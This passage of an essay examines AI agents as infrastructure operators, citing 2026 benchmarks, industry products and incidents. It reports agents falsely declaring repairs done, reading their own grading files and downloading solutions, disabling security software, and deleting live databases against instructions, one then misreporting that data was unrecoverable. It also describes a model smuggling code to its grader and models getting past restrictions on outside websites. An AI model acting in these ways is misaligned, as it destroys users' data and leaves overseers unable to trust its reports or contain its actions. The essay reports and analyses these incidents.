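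Trade reporting is more cautious. De Looper's January 2026 article, *How close are AI-based self-healing networks to a reality?*, uses a simpler scale of three tiers. Most large companies have the first, software that detects faults. Firms such as Cisco and Nokia sell the second, software that picks and applies a remedy. The third, networks that detect, diagnose and repair everything without people, is "still largely aspirational". Some of the doubts come from people who sell the technology, which makes those doubts more credible than the claims made for it. David Idle of Bigleaf Networks said that older equipment often lacks the interfaces and live measurements that automation needs. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, wanted a person to approve any change that is irreversible or has a large effect, and wanted limits on how quickly the software can extend a change.

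Most of these scales would rank an operator with little modern software near the bottom, even if its fibre rings had recovered from cuts in 50 milliseconds for 30 years without human approval. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* that a single scale cannot describe such systems. They rate a system separately on how it makes decisions, how it adapts, what it knows, how much authority people give it and how it communicates with them.

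A protection ring gets the lowest rating for decisions, because it follows one fixed rule, and for adaptation, because the rule never changes. Operators still let it act alone, because its one possible action is easy to test and reverse. Language models are close to the opposite case. Zhang and colleagues describe them as good at interpreting requests, gathering evidence and drafting changes, while conventional controllers with checks and approvals carry the changes out. Three of the eight work for Nokia, which sells such systems, and they are cautious even though the company has an interest in promising more.

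### Robots that handle cables

Inside data centres, machines have begun to do some of the physical work. Many network faults there have simple causes, such as dust on the end of a fibre or a loose plug. A technician usually starts by unplugging the small optical module at the end of the link and plugging it back in. If the fault persists, the technician cleans the glass, then replaces the part. These steps escalate in the same way as Autopilot's reboot, reinstall and replace.

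Microsoft Research's project on self-maintaining networks builds robots that can take hold of a module among densely packed cables, unplug it, inspect and clean the fibre ends, and plug it back in. The researchers argue partly that this would save money. Operators install spare links because a repair can take hours or days, and they would need fewer if a robot on the spot could do the job in minutes. This is the same reasoning as Candea and Fox's case for fast restarts, applied to hardware. A prototype does not prove the saving, though, because a robot could knock a neighbouring cable loose and create a second fault while fixing the first.

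Robotic patch panels are further along. A patch panel is a board where technicians connect fibres by moving plugs, and in the robotic version a mechanical arm moves them on command. DE-CIX, which runs a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, began using one in 2018 and named it Patchy McPatchbot. *TopoOpt* (Wang, Khazraee and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial model that has about 1,000 ports, costs around $100 per port and takes minutes to change its connections. Optical switches that steer light with tiny mirrors change connections in milliseconds, but they have fewer ports and cost about five times as much.

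Once people have run the fibres to one of these panels, an operator can change the building's fibre connections by sending a command. If an excavator damages 100 of the 288 fibres in a cable, the robot can move the important connections to unused fibres that survived, but it cannot repair the damaged ones.

Other machines replace parts. In 2021 Alibaba announced a robot that finds a failed hard disk and swaps it in about four minutes. That time is the company's own figure and covers one standard part in one standard slot. Such robots depend on a building designed around them, with level floors, good light and equipment in known positions.

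A trench beside a road offers none of that. The cable may lie in mud under a gas pipe, at a depth that no longer matches the drawings. The closest thing to an outdoor cable robot from the big technology companies is Bombyx, a machine Facebook showed in 2020 that crawls along a power line and winds new fibre round it. Bombyx was for installing cable, which is easier than repairing it because the crew can choose the route and the day.

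Pilots on repair ships steer remotely operated vehicles that find cables, cut them and bury them again. ITU's working groups want small teams with lightweight vehicles to deal with faults near the shore. Splicing is still skilled handwork on a moving deck. Automating it would save little time, since splicing takes one to three days and the ship takes more than 50 to begin the repair. Even if machines did everything from raising the cable to the final test instantly, they would save perhaps ten days of a typical two-month repair. The cable would spend the rest of that time waiting for an available ship and government approval.

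## Language-model agents as system operators, 2024–2026

Most of an operator's work is reading and typing, which language models can do, although physical repairs such as mending a cable take ships and crews. When one odd order kept crashing the web shop's software, Kubernetes could only restart the software. A language-model agent could read the error in the log, find the line of code that failed, and take the order out of the queue so that other customers could pay. It could then write and test a fix, even though nobody had foreseen the fault or written a rule for it.

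The agent still runs a control loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, typically a command line, a log search and a way to query measurements. It picks a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the output, and the model picks the next command. Engineers had to write log adapters, symptom files and policies for IBM's autonomic managers beforehand. A large model was trained on text that includes manuals, source code and complaints about most widely used products, and it can read a log in whatever wording the product uses.

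A language model's training text does not cover the details of a particular company's system. *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents* (2025) calls this a knowledge gap and proposes agents that learn about an unfamiliar service by exploring it before they manage it.

### A sock shop in 2024

In July 2024, a group from Nanjing University and Microsoft published *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, which adds a question to the title of Kephart and Chess's article. The paper reports tests on Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of small cooperating programs, called microservices, that run on Kubernetes. Each microservice had its own agent, and a manager agent divided larger requests among these agents. The design reduced the four functions of IBM's loop to two. A planner, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the next commands, and an executor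 ran them and returned the output.

The group sorted the work into five levels. To test the upper three, it replaced the product catalogue's software with a version that did not work, used up its processor capacity, or increased traffic until the shop slowed down.

| Level | What the agent has to do | One agent | Agents with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a simple instruction, such as "run three copies" | 100% | not tested |
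| 2 | Plan several steps, such as those for cutting response time | 87% | 58% |
| 3 | Notice that something is wrong | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | Find the cause | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Fix it | 25% | 42% |

The bottom row is based on very few attempts. The single agent succeeded in three of 12 and the managed group in eight of 19. Neither ever dealt with the rising traffic. Some mistakes were elementary. When an agent had to bring a program's processor use below 30 percent of its limit, it lowered the limit, which raised the percentage, and the program stopped working.

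The group concluded that its agents had reached level 3. It had also added hints about Sock Shop to their instructions, such as the label that identifies the catalogue, because the agents wasted steps guessing it, so engineers still had some work to do, though less than before. Although Kephart and Chess had hoped in 2003 to achieve autonomic computing without solving AI, the 2024 paper argues that many of the challenges they listed depend on advances in AI.

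### Ninety faults in live systems

By 2026 several groups were testing stronger agents on harder faults. Their benchmarks often have "SRE" in their names, short for site reliability engineering, Google's term for having software engineers run live services.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 problems, each of which starts a working application on Kubernetes, sends it traffic and breaks something. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system. Another language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist of nine questions about where the fault is, what exactly is wrong and how far the damage reaches. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. After the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

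The group tested Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In half of the runs, the group added two distractions every five minutes, such as a burst of lost network traffic unrelated to the fault.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
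| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Distractions hurt diagnosis because the agents settled on the first plausible anomaly they found. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it did not fit the distraction the agent was already pursuing.

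The averages also combine familiar faults with harder, new ones. Most of the 90 problems resemble those in older benchmarks, with one fault in one application. On the 13 problems of new types, Claude Code's rate of getting both parts right without distractions fell to 28.2 percent, and Codex's fell to 15.4 percent.

In one case, a disk occasionally failed to read. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling every time and never proposed checking the disk. In another, a program gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times, while 3,000 new requests arrived each second. A brief shortage of processor time made every request late, and each second's requests could add up to 90,000 retries. The system stayed overloaded after the shortage had passed, much as AWS's servers did in 2011. No agent worked out that the retry settings and the limited capacity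 had together caused the collapse.

Diagnosis alone has proved hard for language models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, worked with IBM on ITBench-AA, a separate test of diagnosis in which a model has to name the parts responsible for a Kubernetes failure and loses credit for each part it names wrongly. When the test launched in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent. Longer investigations did not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 steps on average and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

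### Knowing when a repair is finished

SREGym checks a repair once. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic running for three minutes after the agent finishes and counts errors and delays. It then restarts the repaired service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair holds. It also fails any agent that damages data or changes something outside the task's limits.

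Their 20 tasks ran on three applications, the largest of which imitated the workplace chat program Slack and had 47 groups of running programs. Ten models attempted each task three times at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials of up to an hour each. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at its second-highest effort level. The top score is 64.3 percent in the paper's abstract but 60.0 percent in its detailed results.

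For each task, the group knew a set of actions that would fix it. Agents took the first of these actions after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out the whole set, but only 966 of those trials passed and the other 672 failed.

In 340 of the 672 trials, the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy. Sometimes a backlog of messages was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the fix did not clear up. Another 329 trials failed a safety check, usually because the agent had kept making changes. In 145 of these it moved a database's maintenance period to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it raised a previously correct limit on database connections above the permitted maximum.

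Agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72 percent of the time, while those that continued for ten minutes or more passed 19 percent. Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because agents that stopped quickly did better than those that took at least five minutes to stop on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough of both. Agents both stopped too early and went on too long, and the remedy for both mistakes is to leave the fix alone and watch the service under load until it recovers.

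Across the eight models with five reasoning-effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. The cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

In a side experiment, a hidden process restored a fault about once a second, so no repair could last. One model configuration made 17 attempts and reported the fault fixed in 11. Each false report followed a test that succeeded in the second before the fault returned. A person might have made the same mistake, but one more test a minute later would have exposed it.

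### Sixty faults in an hour

Real operators rarely get faults one at a time, each with a notice that something is broken. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of an application for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults during the first hour, at an increasing rate. On average, about six faults were active at once, and the agent was notified only by a stream of alerts. Some faults came from code changes that contained a plausible mistake but had passed the project's tests, so the right fix could be either to restore the previous version or to correct the code.

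Each fault earns up to three points. The agent gets one for connecting the fault's alerts to an incident, a second for then naming the responsible part and what is wrong with it, and a third for then repairing it in time. The score is the share of all possible points. Suppose an agent connects 45 of 60 faults to incidents, locates 30 of those and repairs one:

*score* = 100 × (45 + 30 + 1) / (3 × 60) ≈ 42.

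That is close to the best real result, 41.3, scored by Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group alerts and a language model for the rest. A program with no AI came second with 33.5, beating 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model. It followed a runbook, a list of standard procedures for operators. It looked up each alert in a table and restarted the affected program, added copies or went back to the previous version. It also had the highest repair rate, 2.4 percent, against 2.3 percent for the best language-model method.

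The group got these poor results with two low-cost models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run, so the figures do not describe the strongest agents. The benchmark also removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and later repairs did not count. The agent could act only once every two minutes, for 110 seconds. In 2019, Google's engineers needed 76 minutes to find the cause of their outage and stop it. Nobody ran the marathon with human operators, who might not have repaired many of the faults in time either.

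In one run, a deployment had specified a program version that did not exist. Claude Code identified the affected service, then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a third that a safety program rejected. Finally, it rolled back to the previous version, which was the correct fix, but the benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the fix could take effect.

A simple agent on Kimi K2.5 handled 16.7 percent of faults from start to finish when a run had five, 6.7 percent when it had ten, and none in the full marathon. The short runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not fully explain the difference.

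Tian and colleagues also counted failed and slow requests and compared them with a run in which nobody acted. By this measure, the runbook left customers 11 percent worse off than doing nothing. The best result, an improvement of 23 percent, came from an agent that repaired nothing in time, so chance probably affects the measure a good deal.

All these tests used models from before November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and the best scores will probably rise. None of them tested people on the same tasks. DBA-Bench compared people and models on database tasks, and the people did far better.

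### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

In most of these tests, agents diagnosed faults more often than they fixed them. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, isolated the step between diagnosis and repair. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop, covering eight kinds of fault in six of its programs. A model read the logs and measurements and named the faulty program and the kind of fault. It then chose a repair from a short list, such as restarting a program or raising its memory limit, and specified what to apply it to.

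The strongest models in the study, all from Chinese developers, named the right program in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents, but only 36.8 to 60.3 percent of their repairs were valid. Even when a model had both the program and the kind of fault right, it chose an invalid repair in 39.5 to 62.0 percent of cases. For GLM, the best of them, the arithmetic is

*valid repairs* = 0.997 correct diagnoses × 0.605 valid after a correct diagnosis ≈ 0.603.

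Almost all of the loss came after the diagnosis. About two-thirds of the invalid repairs used the wrong operation. For example, when a program cannot look up another's network address, a restart leaves the lookup broken. Most of the other invalid repairs used a sensible operation but left the plan incomplete.

Part of the gap exists because a correct diagnosis can omit details that a repair needs. "A DNS fault in the cart program" is a correct diagnosis, but a repair must also specify which connection to fix. Qi and colleagues used a fixed table to turn the correct diagnosis of each incident into a repair. Because the diagnoses lacked some of the necessary details, the repairs were valid for only 59.9 percent of incidents, about the same share as GLM's.

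The size of the gap depends heavily on one kind of fault. None of the five strongest models produced a valid repair for any of the 96 incidents with broken address lookups. Without those incidents, GLM's rate would be about 88 percent. Clark and colleagues have also objected to the type of tool Qi's group used to cause the faults. It imitates a symptom for as long as it runs, so the only true repair is to switch the tool off, and what counts as valid is partly a matter of convention. Still, when Qi's group tried one model's plans on a running system, all the faults that a restart or extra copies could fix went away.

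In SREGym, by contrast, Claude Code and Stratus repaired more faults than they diagnosed, because the benchmark requires a detailed diagnosis and because a repair can work by luck. Claude Code's repairs succeeded 83.6 percent of the time after a correct diagnosis and 54.1 percent after a wrong one. Given its diagnosis rate, about a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Candea and Fox's restarts also relied on the fact that a repair can work without a correct diagnosis.

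*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the state in which agents leave a system, which affects whether their repairs last. Its 12 tasks, based partly on interviews with operators at university computing centres, include removing a dead machine from a database, rebuilding damaged storage and switching a physical server back on through its remote power control. Nearly all of the 18 combinations of agent and model managed to switch the server back on.

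Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, had the best average score, 89.2 percent, though only 77.8 percent of its attempts were perfect. Across all agents, 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the service worked again passed, compared with 80.9 percent of the checks on whether the repair lasted, for example through a restart, and 38.9 percent of the checks on cleaning up. The three types of check come from different tasks, and only two tasks tested cleaning up, so the last figure is weak evidence about operators' work in general.

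Repairs often fail to last because computers keep many settings in two places. A command changes the setting in use, while a file holds the value that the machine loads when it starts. If an agent changes only the setting in use, the service recovers but the fault returns at the next restart. The cleanup failures mostly involved records. One task copied a real incident at a computing centre, where a rebuilt server had a new identity that did not match the central register. Good agents corrected the mismatch and got the data flowing, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left the incident marked as open, so the centre's staff would have kept treating it as unsolved.

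Some agents caused damage while only trying to inspect data. SQLite, a small database program, writes recent changes to a separate log before it merges them into the main file. One task required the agent to recover data from a damaged log. Opening the database in the ordinary way can make SQLite delete the log, along with the evidence needed for the recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made a mistake of this kind at least once. General knowledge of databases was not enough without a careful operator's habit of copying the files first.

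### What companies let agents do

The large companies began with diagnosis, where a mistake wastes an engineer's time but doesn't take down a service. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described RCACopilot, which collected data using procedures engineers had written for each type of alert, then used a language model to compare the incident with earlier ones and predict the category of its cause. On a year's worth of Microsoft incidents, it predicted the correct category about 77 percent of the time. The same year, Meta reported on a model that ranked recent code changes by how likely they were to have caused a fault. In tests on past investigations, its top five suggestions included the change responsible in 42 percent of cases.

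The operators themselves reported both figures, and neither system carried out repairs. The figures also measure easier tasks than SREGym does. Naming a category is easier than naming a wrong port number, and an engineer given a list of five suspects still has to test them.

Commercial products followed in 2025. AWS DevOps Agent, which Amazon announced that December, investigates alarms without waiting for approval and proposes a fix, but at launch it left the customer's engineers to carry it out. Amazon said the agent had found the root cause in an estimated 86 percent of escalated problems inside the company. Customers can set Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent to propose each change and wait for approval, or to act alone within the permissions they have given it. Devin Oncall, from the coding company Cognition, responds to an alert first and calls a person if it needs one.

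These choices follow IBM's 2003 plan to let software act alone as people came to trust it. Amazon's 86 percent figure gives little reason for trust, because it is the company's own estimate and covers only diagnosis. In the tests above, the trouble began after diagnosis.

Vendors have started to use the academic benchmarks. According to Clark and colleagues, Cognition used SREGym for its release of Devin Oncall, and Datadog, a monitoring company, used it for a model trained specifically for operations work. Benchmark results are better evidence than testimonials, but models trained for a public test may do better on it than in a customer's system. Clark and colleagues also found that in two earlier benchmarks, agents could find the program that caused the faults and simply switch it off.

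### Damage done by agents

Agents have caused outages as well as investigated them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, causing a disruption of about 13 hours to a service that customers use to track their spending. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. A person could have, but an operator who knew the system would probably not have chosen to delete it. In March, Business Insider reported that Amazon had tightened its controls on code changes after several outages, one of which AI had caused.

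A similar, well-known incident preceded the coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing it. He had told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating its agents' development databases from the live ones, as professional software teams ordinarily do.

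It is hard to say how common this is, since companies report only what they must. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ji, Zhang and others in which coding agents given incomplete operations instructions overstepped a limit in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Most of these oversteps are probably harmless, so the figures don't show how often agents cause damage. But the problem Kephart described, in which administrators leave what seems obvious out of policy rules, now arises in plain-English requests.

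*InfraBench* used another language model to review the logged commands for danger. It flagged 27 of 16,511. Three destroyed data, including one in which the agent erased a database machine's contents to make it rejoin its group. Two switched off a security program on all seven machines of a cluster because one of its rules was in the way. The other 22 were attempts to look at the grading system. One agent read the files that held its own scores, and another downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues warn that the review was incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

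A more serious case occurred in an early version of *Incident-Arena*, where the researchers had accidentally made a task impossible to complete. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program, disguised it as login data and sent it to the machine that graded the test, and the machine ran it. No one had asked for an attack, but the agent had a goal it was blocked from reaching and the skill to get around the block. An operations agent in a company's network will also be blocked every day, usually for good reasons.

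Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described similar behaviour on outside websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Its Claude models had taken actions nobody intended, usually by finding a way past a restriction. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had filed it as spam, and they objected that Anthropic took two months to notice and tell them. Anthropic judged the overall harm to be minimal.

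Firm limits outside the model seem to help. In *SRE-Marathon*, a conventional program checked every change before it took effect and blocked a short list of forbidden operations, such as deleting everything or reading passwords. No agent tried any of these, but one aimed 35 percent of its changes at parts of the system unrelated to the incident. A list of forbidden commands does not catch such changes, because restarting a healthy program is permitted. Anthropic chose a blunter limit after its October findings and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

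## What the record implies for general AI

chiamarc asked about the cable cut on 17 January 2025, eleven months before Amazon announced its agent for investigating outages. The question comes from a thread on the forum LessWrong under *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an essay which argues that people will keep earning wages because even a very capable AI has limits and will leave some tasks to them. A reader, Eivind Kjorstad, objected that nobody would pay a person $25 an hour if a machine could do every task better for $0.25. chiamarc replied that no such machine exists. Before human labour could quickly lose its value, researchers would have to stop language models from making things up, and would have to build systems that look after both logical and physical infrastructure.

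The comment is a few sentences in a dispute about wages, and its only evidence is the 25 years. The view behind it can be stated more strongly.

### The argument at full strength

Keeping computers running is one of the thousands of jobs a general AI would have to do, so it should be easier to automate than all of them together. It is also unusually well suited to automation, because nearly everything an operator touches is already digital, a program can check within seconds whether a service responds, and the people who could write the software are often the ones on call. Companies with excellent engineers and a lot of money at stake have worked on automating it for decades, and they still employ operators. If they have not fully automated it under these conditions, hospitals and building sites are unlikely to be easier. Some of the work is also physical, so software alone cannot do it.

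The weakest premise is that the long effort fell short. The large cloud companies automated much of the work, so "very little idea how to make them" is wrong about much of it. But engineers did not achieve IBM's larger aim of running a company's whole mix of products from its business goals.

Eben Haber's view that self-management needs a machine with a human grasp of language also weakens the premise that self-management is narrower than general competence. If he was right, engineers who tried to build self-managing systems without such a machine would have fallen short whatever a general AI could have done.

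Some rough probabilities show how much depends on this. Take someone who starts out undecided, giving 50 percent to the view that a general AI would run infrastructure well. If that view is true and the hard part needs general intelligence, engineers working without it would still have fallen short with a probability of perhaps 90 percent. If the view is false because the job is hard for some deeper reason, the probability is perhaps 99 percent. After 25 years of falling short, the person should believe the view with a probability of

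0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48 percent.

The record has moved their estimate by two points. Someone who shares the founders' confidence that general intelligence was unnecessary would expect success without it, so they might replace the 90 percent with 40 and end up at 29 percent. The history therefore counts heavily against general AI only for people who think the founders were right that the job didn't require it, and the history is itself a reason to doubt that.

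Other parts of the record give less reason for optimism, because they show that people, who already have general intelligence, do not run infrastructure easily either. AWS's engineers wrote the software behind the October 2025 outage and still needed over 14 hours to end it. An AI that matched those engineers would presumably write similar bugs.

### What an organisation has and a model lacks

People run the world's infrastructure today, so an AI that could match them could presumably run it too. This is nearly true by definition for the intellectual part of the work, but that doesn't mean such an AI exists. The models of July 2026 did not match people, who were far better at repairing databases.

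A better answer from defenders of chiamarc's view is that organisations, not individuals, run infrastructure. Organisations have local knowledge, authority, spare parts and people to do physical work. Being more intelligent would not have got IBM's administrator into the misconfigured web server any sooner, because a colleague controlled access to it.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each have local knowledge of which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge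 because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's case is stronger for computer operations than for chip factories, because operators leave records. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, says an Amazon team's agent could use years of procedures, alarm notes and incident reviews from the start. But trial and error is a poor way to learn on a live payment system. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the general problem that developers must test a system in real conditions to find its failures, which takes time, and people may not want to be the ones it is tested on.

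Organisations decide how much authority to give AI, and most are keeping final approval for people. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 90 percent of respondents plan to pursue autonomous IT, while 77 percent require human approval. Riverbed sells network-monitoring software, so it would have had more reason to play down the second figure than the first.

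Researchers disagree about how long such caution will last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this position in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks such delays hardly matter. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that the few extra years companies might take to adopt general AI are small compared with the uncertainty over whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks it would spread less like cars or railways and more like a supply of skilled workers looking for jobs.

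Cotra, in a January 2026 essay on AI that could survive without people, doubts that regulation, culture or physical shortages would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than about two years once the abilities exist. She argues that the industry deals little with consumers, regulators mostly leave it alone, its companies already automate whatever they can, and they could buy a supplier that lagged behind. None of this is true of a hospital that depends on a dozen software suppliers, or of a telephone company. AT&T took nearly a century to finish automating its switchboards. Cotra could be right about the companies that build AI while Kapoor and his co-authors are right about most others, which own most of the cables.

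### Three claims that people run together

"AI will run infrastructure" can mean at least three things, and a cut cable separates them.

| Claim | Who diagnoses and reroutes | Who arranges the repair | Who joins the fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the screen work | AI and ordinary software | People | People |
| AI directs the crews | AI and ordinary software | AI | People |
| AI runs everything | AI and ordinary software | AI | Robots |

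chiamarc's question about the cable is a strong objection to the claim in the bottom row, a weak one to the middle row, and no objection to the top one, since today's network operators do not splice fibre either.

### The screen work

The evidence is best for screen work, though much of it comes from companies that sell the agents. In Somarouthu's example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling. An agent built on Kiro put a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, having ruled out the competing explanations, and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis, made a decision and typed a single sentence. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9 percent only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. This division of labour is sensible because Kiro's agent had deleted a live AWS environment the previous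 December.

Microsoft's figures are larger and harder to interpret. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, compares two company announcements. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that its agents had "mitigated" more than 35,000 internal incidents and saved engineers more than 20,000 hours. In April it wrote that they had "handled autonomously" more than 35,000 incidents and saved more than 50,000 hours. It did not explain the extra 30,000 hours or define either phrase, so an agent that wrote a good summary and then waited for a person might count as having handled an incident.

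Microsoft also reported that incidents in one service, Azure App Service, took three minutes to bring under control with the agent and an average of 40.5 hours with people alone. Dividing the larger saving by the number of incidents gives a clue to what happened:

50,000 hours / 35,000 incidents ≈ 1.4 hours per incident.

If App Service's incidents were like the others, people were working for only a small part of those 40.5 hours. The rest was spent waiting for someone to notice the problem, become free or find the right colleague. An agent can remove most of that wait by starting at once, even if it is no better an engineer than the person it replaces. The improvement would be valuable, but it would be poor evidence of how well the agent handles hard faults.

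Alex Palcuie, who keeps Anthropic's own services running, said in the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that the company's model Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still confuses correlation with causation when it looks for a root cause. Palcuie concluded that automated operators cannot yet replace human judgment. Smaller teams may gain most for now, because they have the fewest people to search logs at night. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that agents are helping such teams find causes and apply patches faster.

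Some forecasters expect this gap to close very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose to have only AI researchers over having the world's best human researchers and no AI. They shortened their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Research, like operations, is done on a computer, so an AI this good at research would probably also be very good at running infrastructure.

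Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's fast progress on tasks whose success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. An operator's job includes both kinds of task. A program can check whether the payment page loads, so developers can train a model on that outcome millions of times. It is much harder to check automatically that a repair will last, that it did not harm related systems and that it is what the business wanted. The agents in the 2026 benchmarks did worse at making lasting repairs than at restoring service.

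### Ten incidents a month

Good agents would not remove the need for operators in proportion to the work they do. If a company has 200 incidents a month and 95 percent of them need nobody, then

200 × (1 − 0.95) = 10

still need a person, and they can come at any hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours. Covering all of them takes five people at 144 hours each, whether there are ten incidents or 200.

Suppose the 200 incidents used to take an hour each, and the ten that remain are harder and take four. Incident work has fallen from 200 hours a month to 40, a drop of 80 percent rather than 95, and the rota still has five people. The biggest change is in how often each of them handles a real incident.

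| Share that agents handle | Incidents left each month | How often each of five engineers gets one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 times a month |
| 95% | 10 | Twice a month |
| 99% | 2 | Every two and a half months |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | Every two years or so |

Bainbridge saw this problem in control rooms, and working engineers have begun to raise it about agents. Kalache, who built a prototype of a self-healing system at LinkedIn in 2012, is pleased that the idea now works but fears the same loss of practice (*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, 2026). Elizabeth (2026), in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, asks whether people get worse at the remaining 5 percent when AI handles 95 percent. The worry is reasonable, but neither writer has measured how fast the skill fades. Drills can replace some of the practice, but they take working hours that the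 headline saving leaves out.

Companies can also share on-call engineers. Five companies like this one would have 5 × 40 = 200 hours of incidents a month in total, the same as one company's engineers used to handle, so one rota of five could replace five rotas of five. Cloud providers already save money this way. The drawback is that a shared engineer knows less about each company's systems, and that knowledge matters in the hard incidents.

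This calculation favors the agents by assuming that they know which ten incidents to hand over. In *Incident-Arena*, agents declared success on a service that was still unhealthy in 340 of 3,000 trials. At that rate they would wrongly close about 21 of the 190 incidents they kept. The benchmark faults are harder than a typical night's alarms, so the real figure would probably be lower, but someone would still have to find the wrongly closed incidents.

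### Directing the crews

An AI that can do an operator's screen work could probably also arrange repairs. When a cable breaks, the network managers at a telephone company call a repair crew instead of splicing it themselves. One answer to chiamarc is that a general AI would do the same.

Software already assigns physical work to people, for example through Facebook's repair tickets. To manage a whole repair, an AI would need more new permissions than new abilities, because it would have to spend money, sign contracts and deal with officials. The evidence for this claim is mostly indirect. The operations benchmarks of 2026 tested agents on software, and none required an agent to get a repair crew to a site.

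Cotra takes the idea much further, describing a population of AIs that depends on people with no special training, who wear head cameras and take instructions from the AIs through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can cost-effectively do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. In the LessWrong thread, another commenter guessed that low-paid workers might earn a little doing physical work for an AI overseer.

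Such an overseer might not speed up cable repairs by much. Its instructions through an earpiece would not enable a novice to splice cable. It could shorten the wait for a ship a little by scheduling the world's fleet better, but it could not make a government sign a permit. Kapoor and his co-authors use clinical trials as their example of this kind of obstacle. In their view, an analysis of the claim that AI will cure most diseases should start from the fact that trials take years, then ask whether trials could safely be faster. The equivalent for cables is advance approval of repair ships, which depends on officials more than on intelligence.

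### Running with nobody

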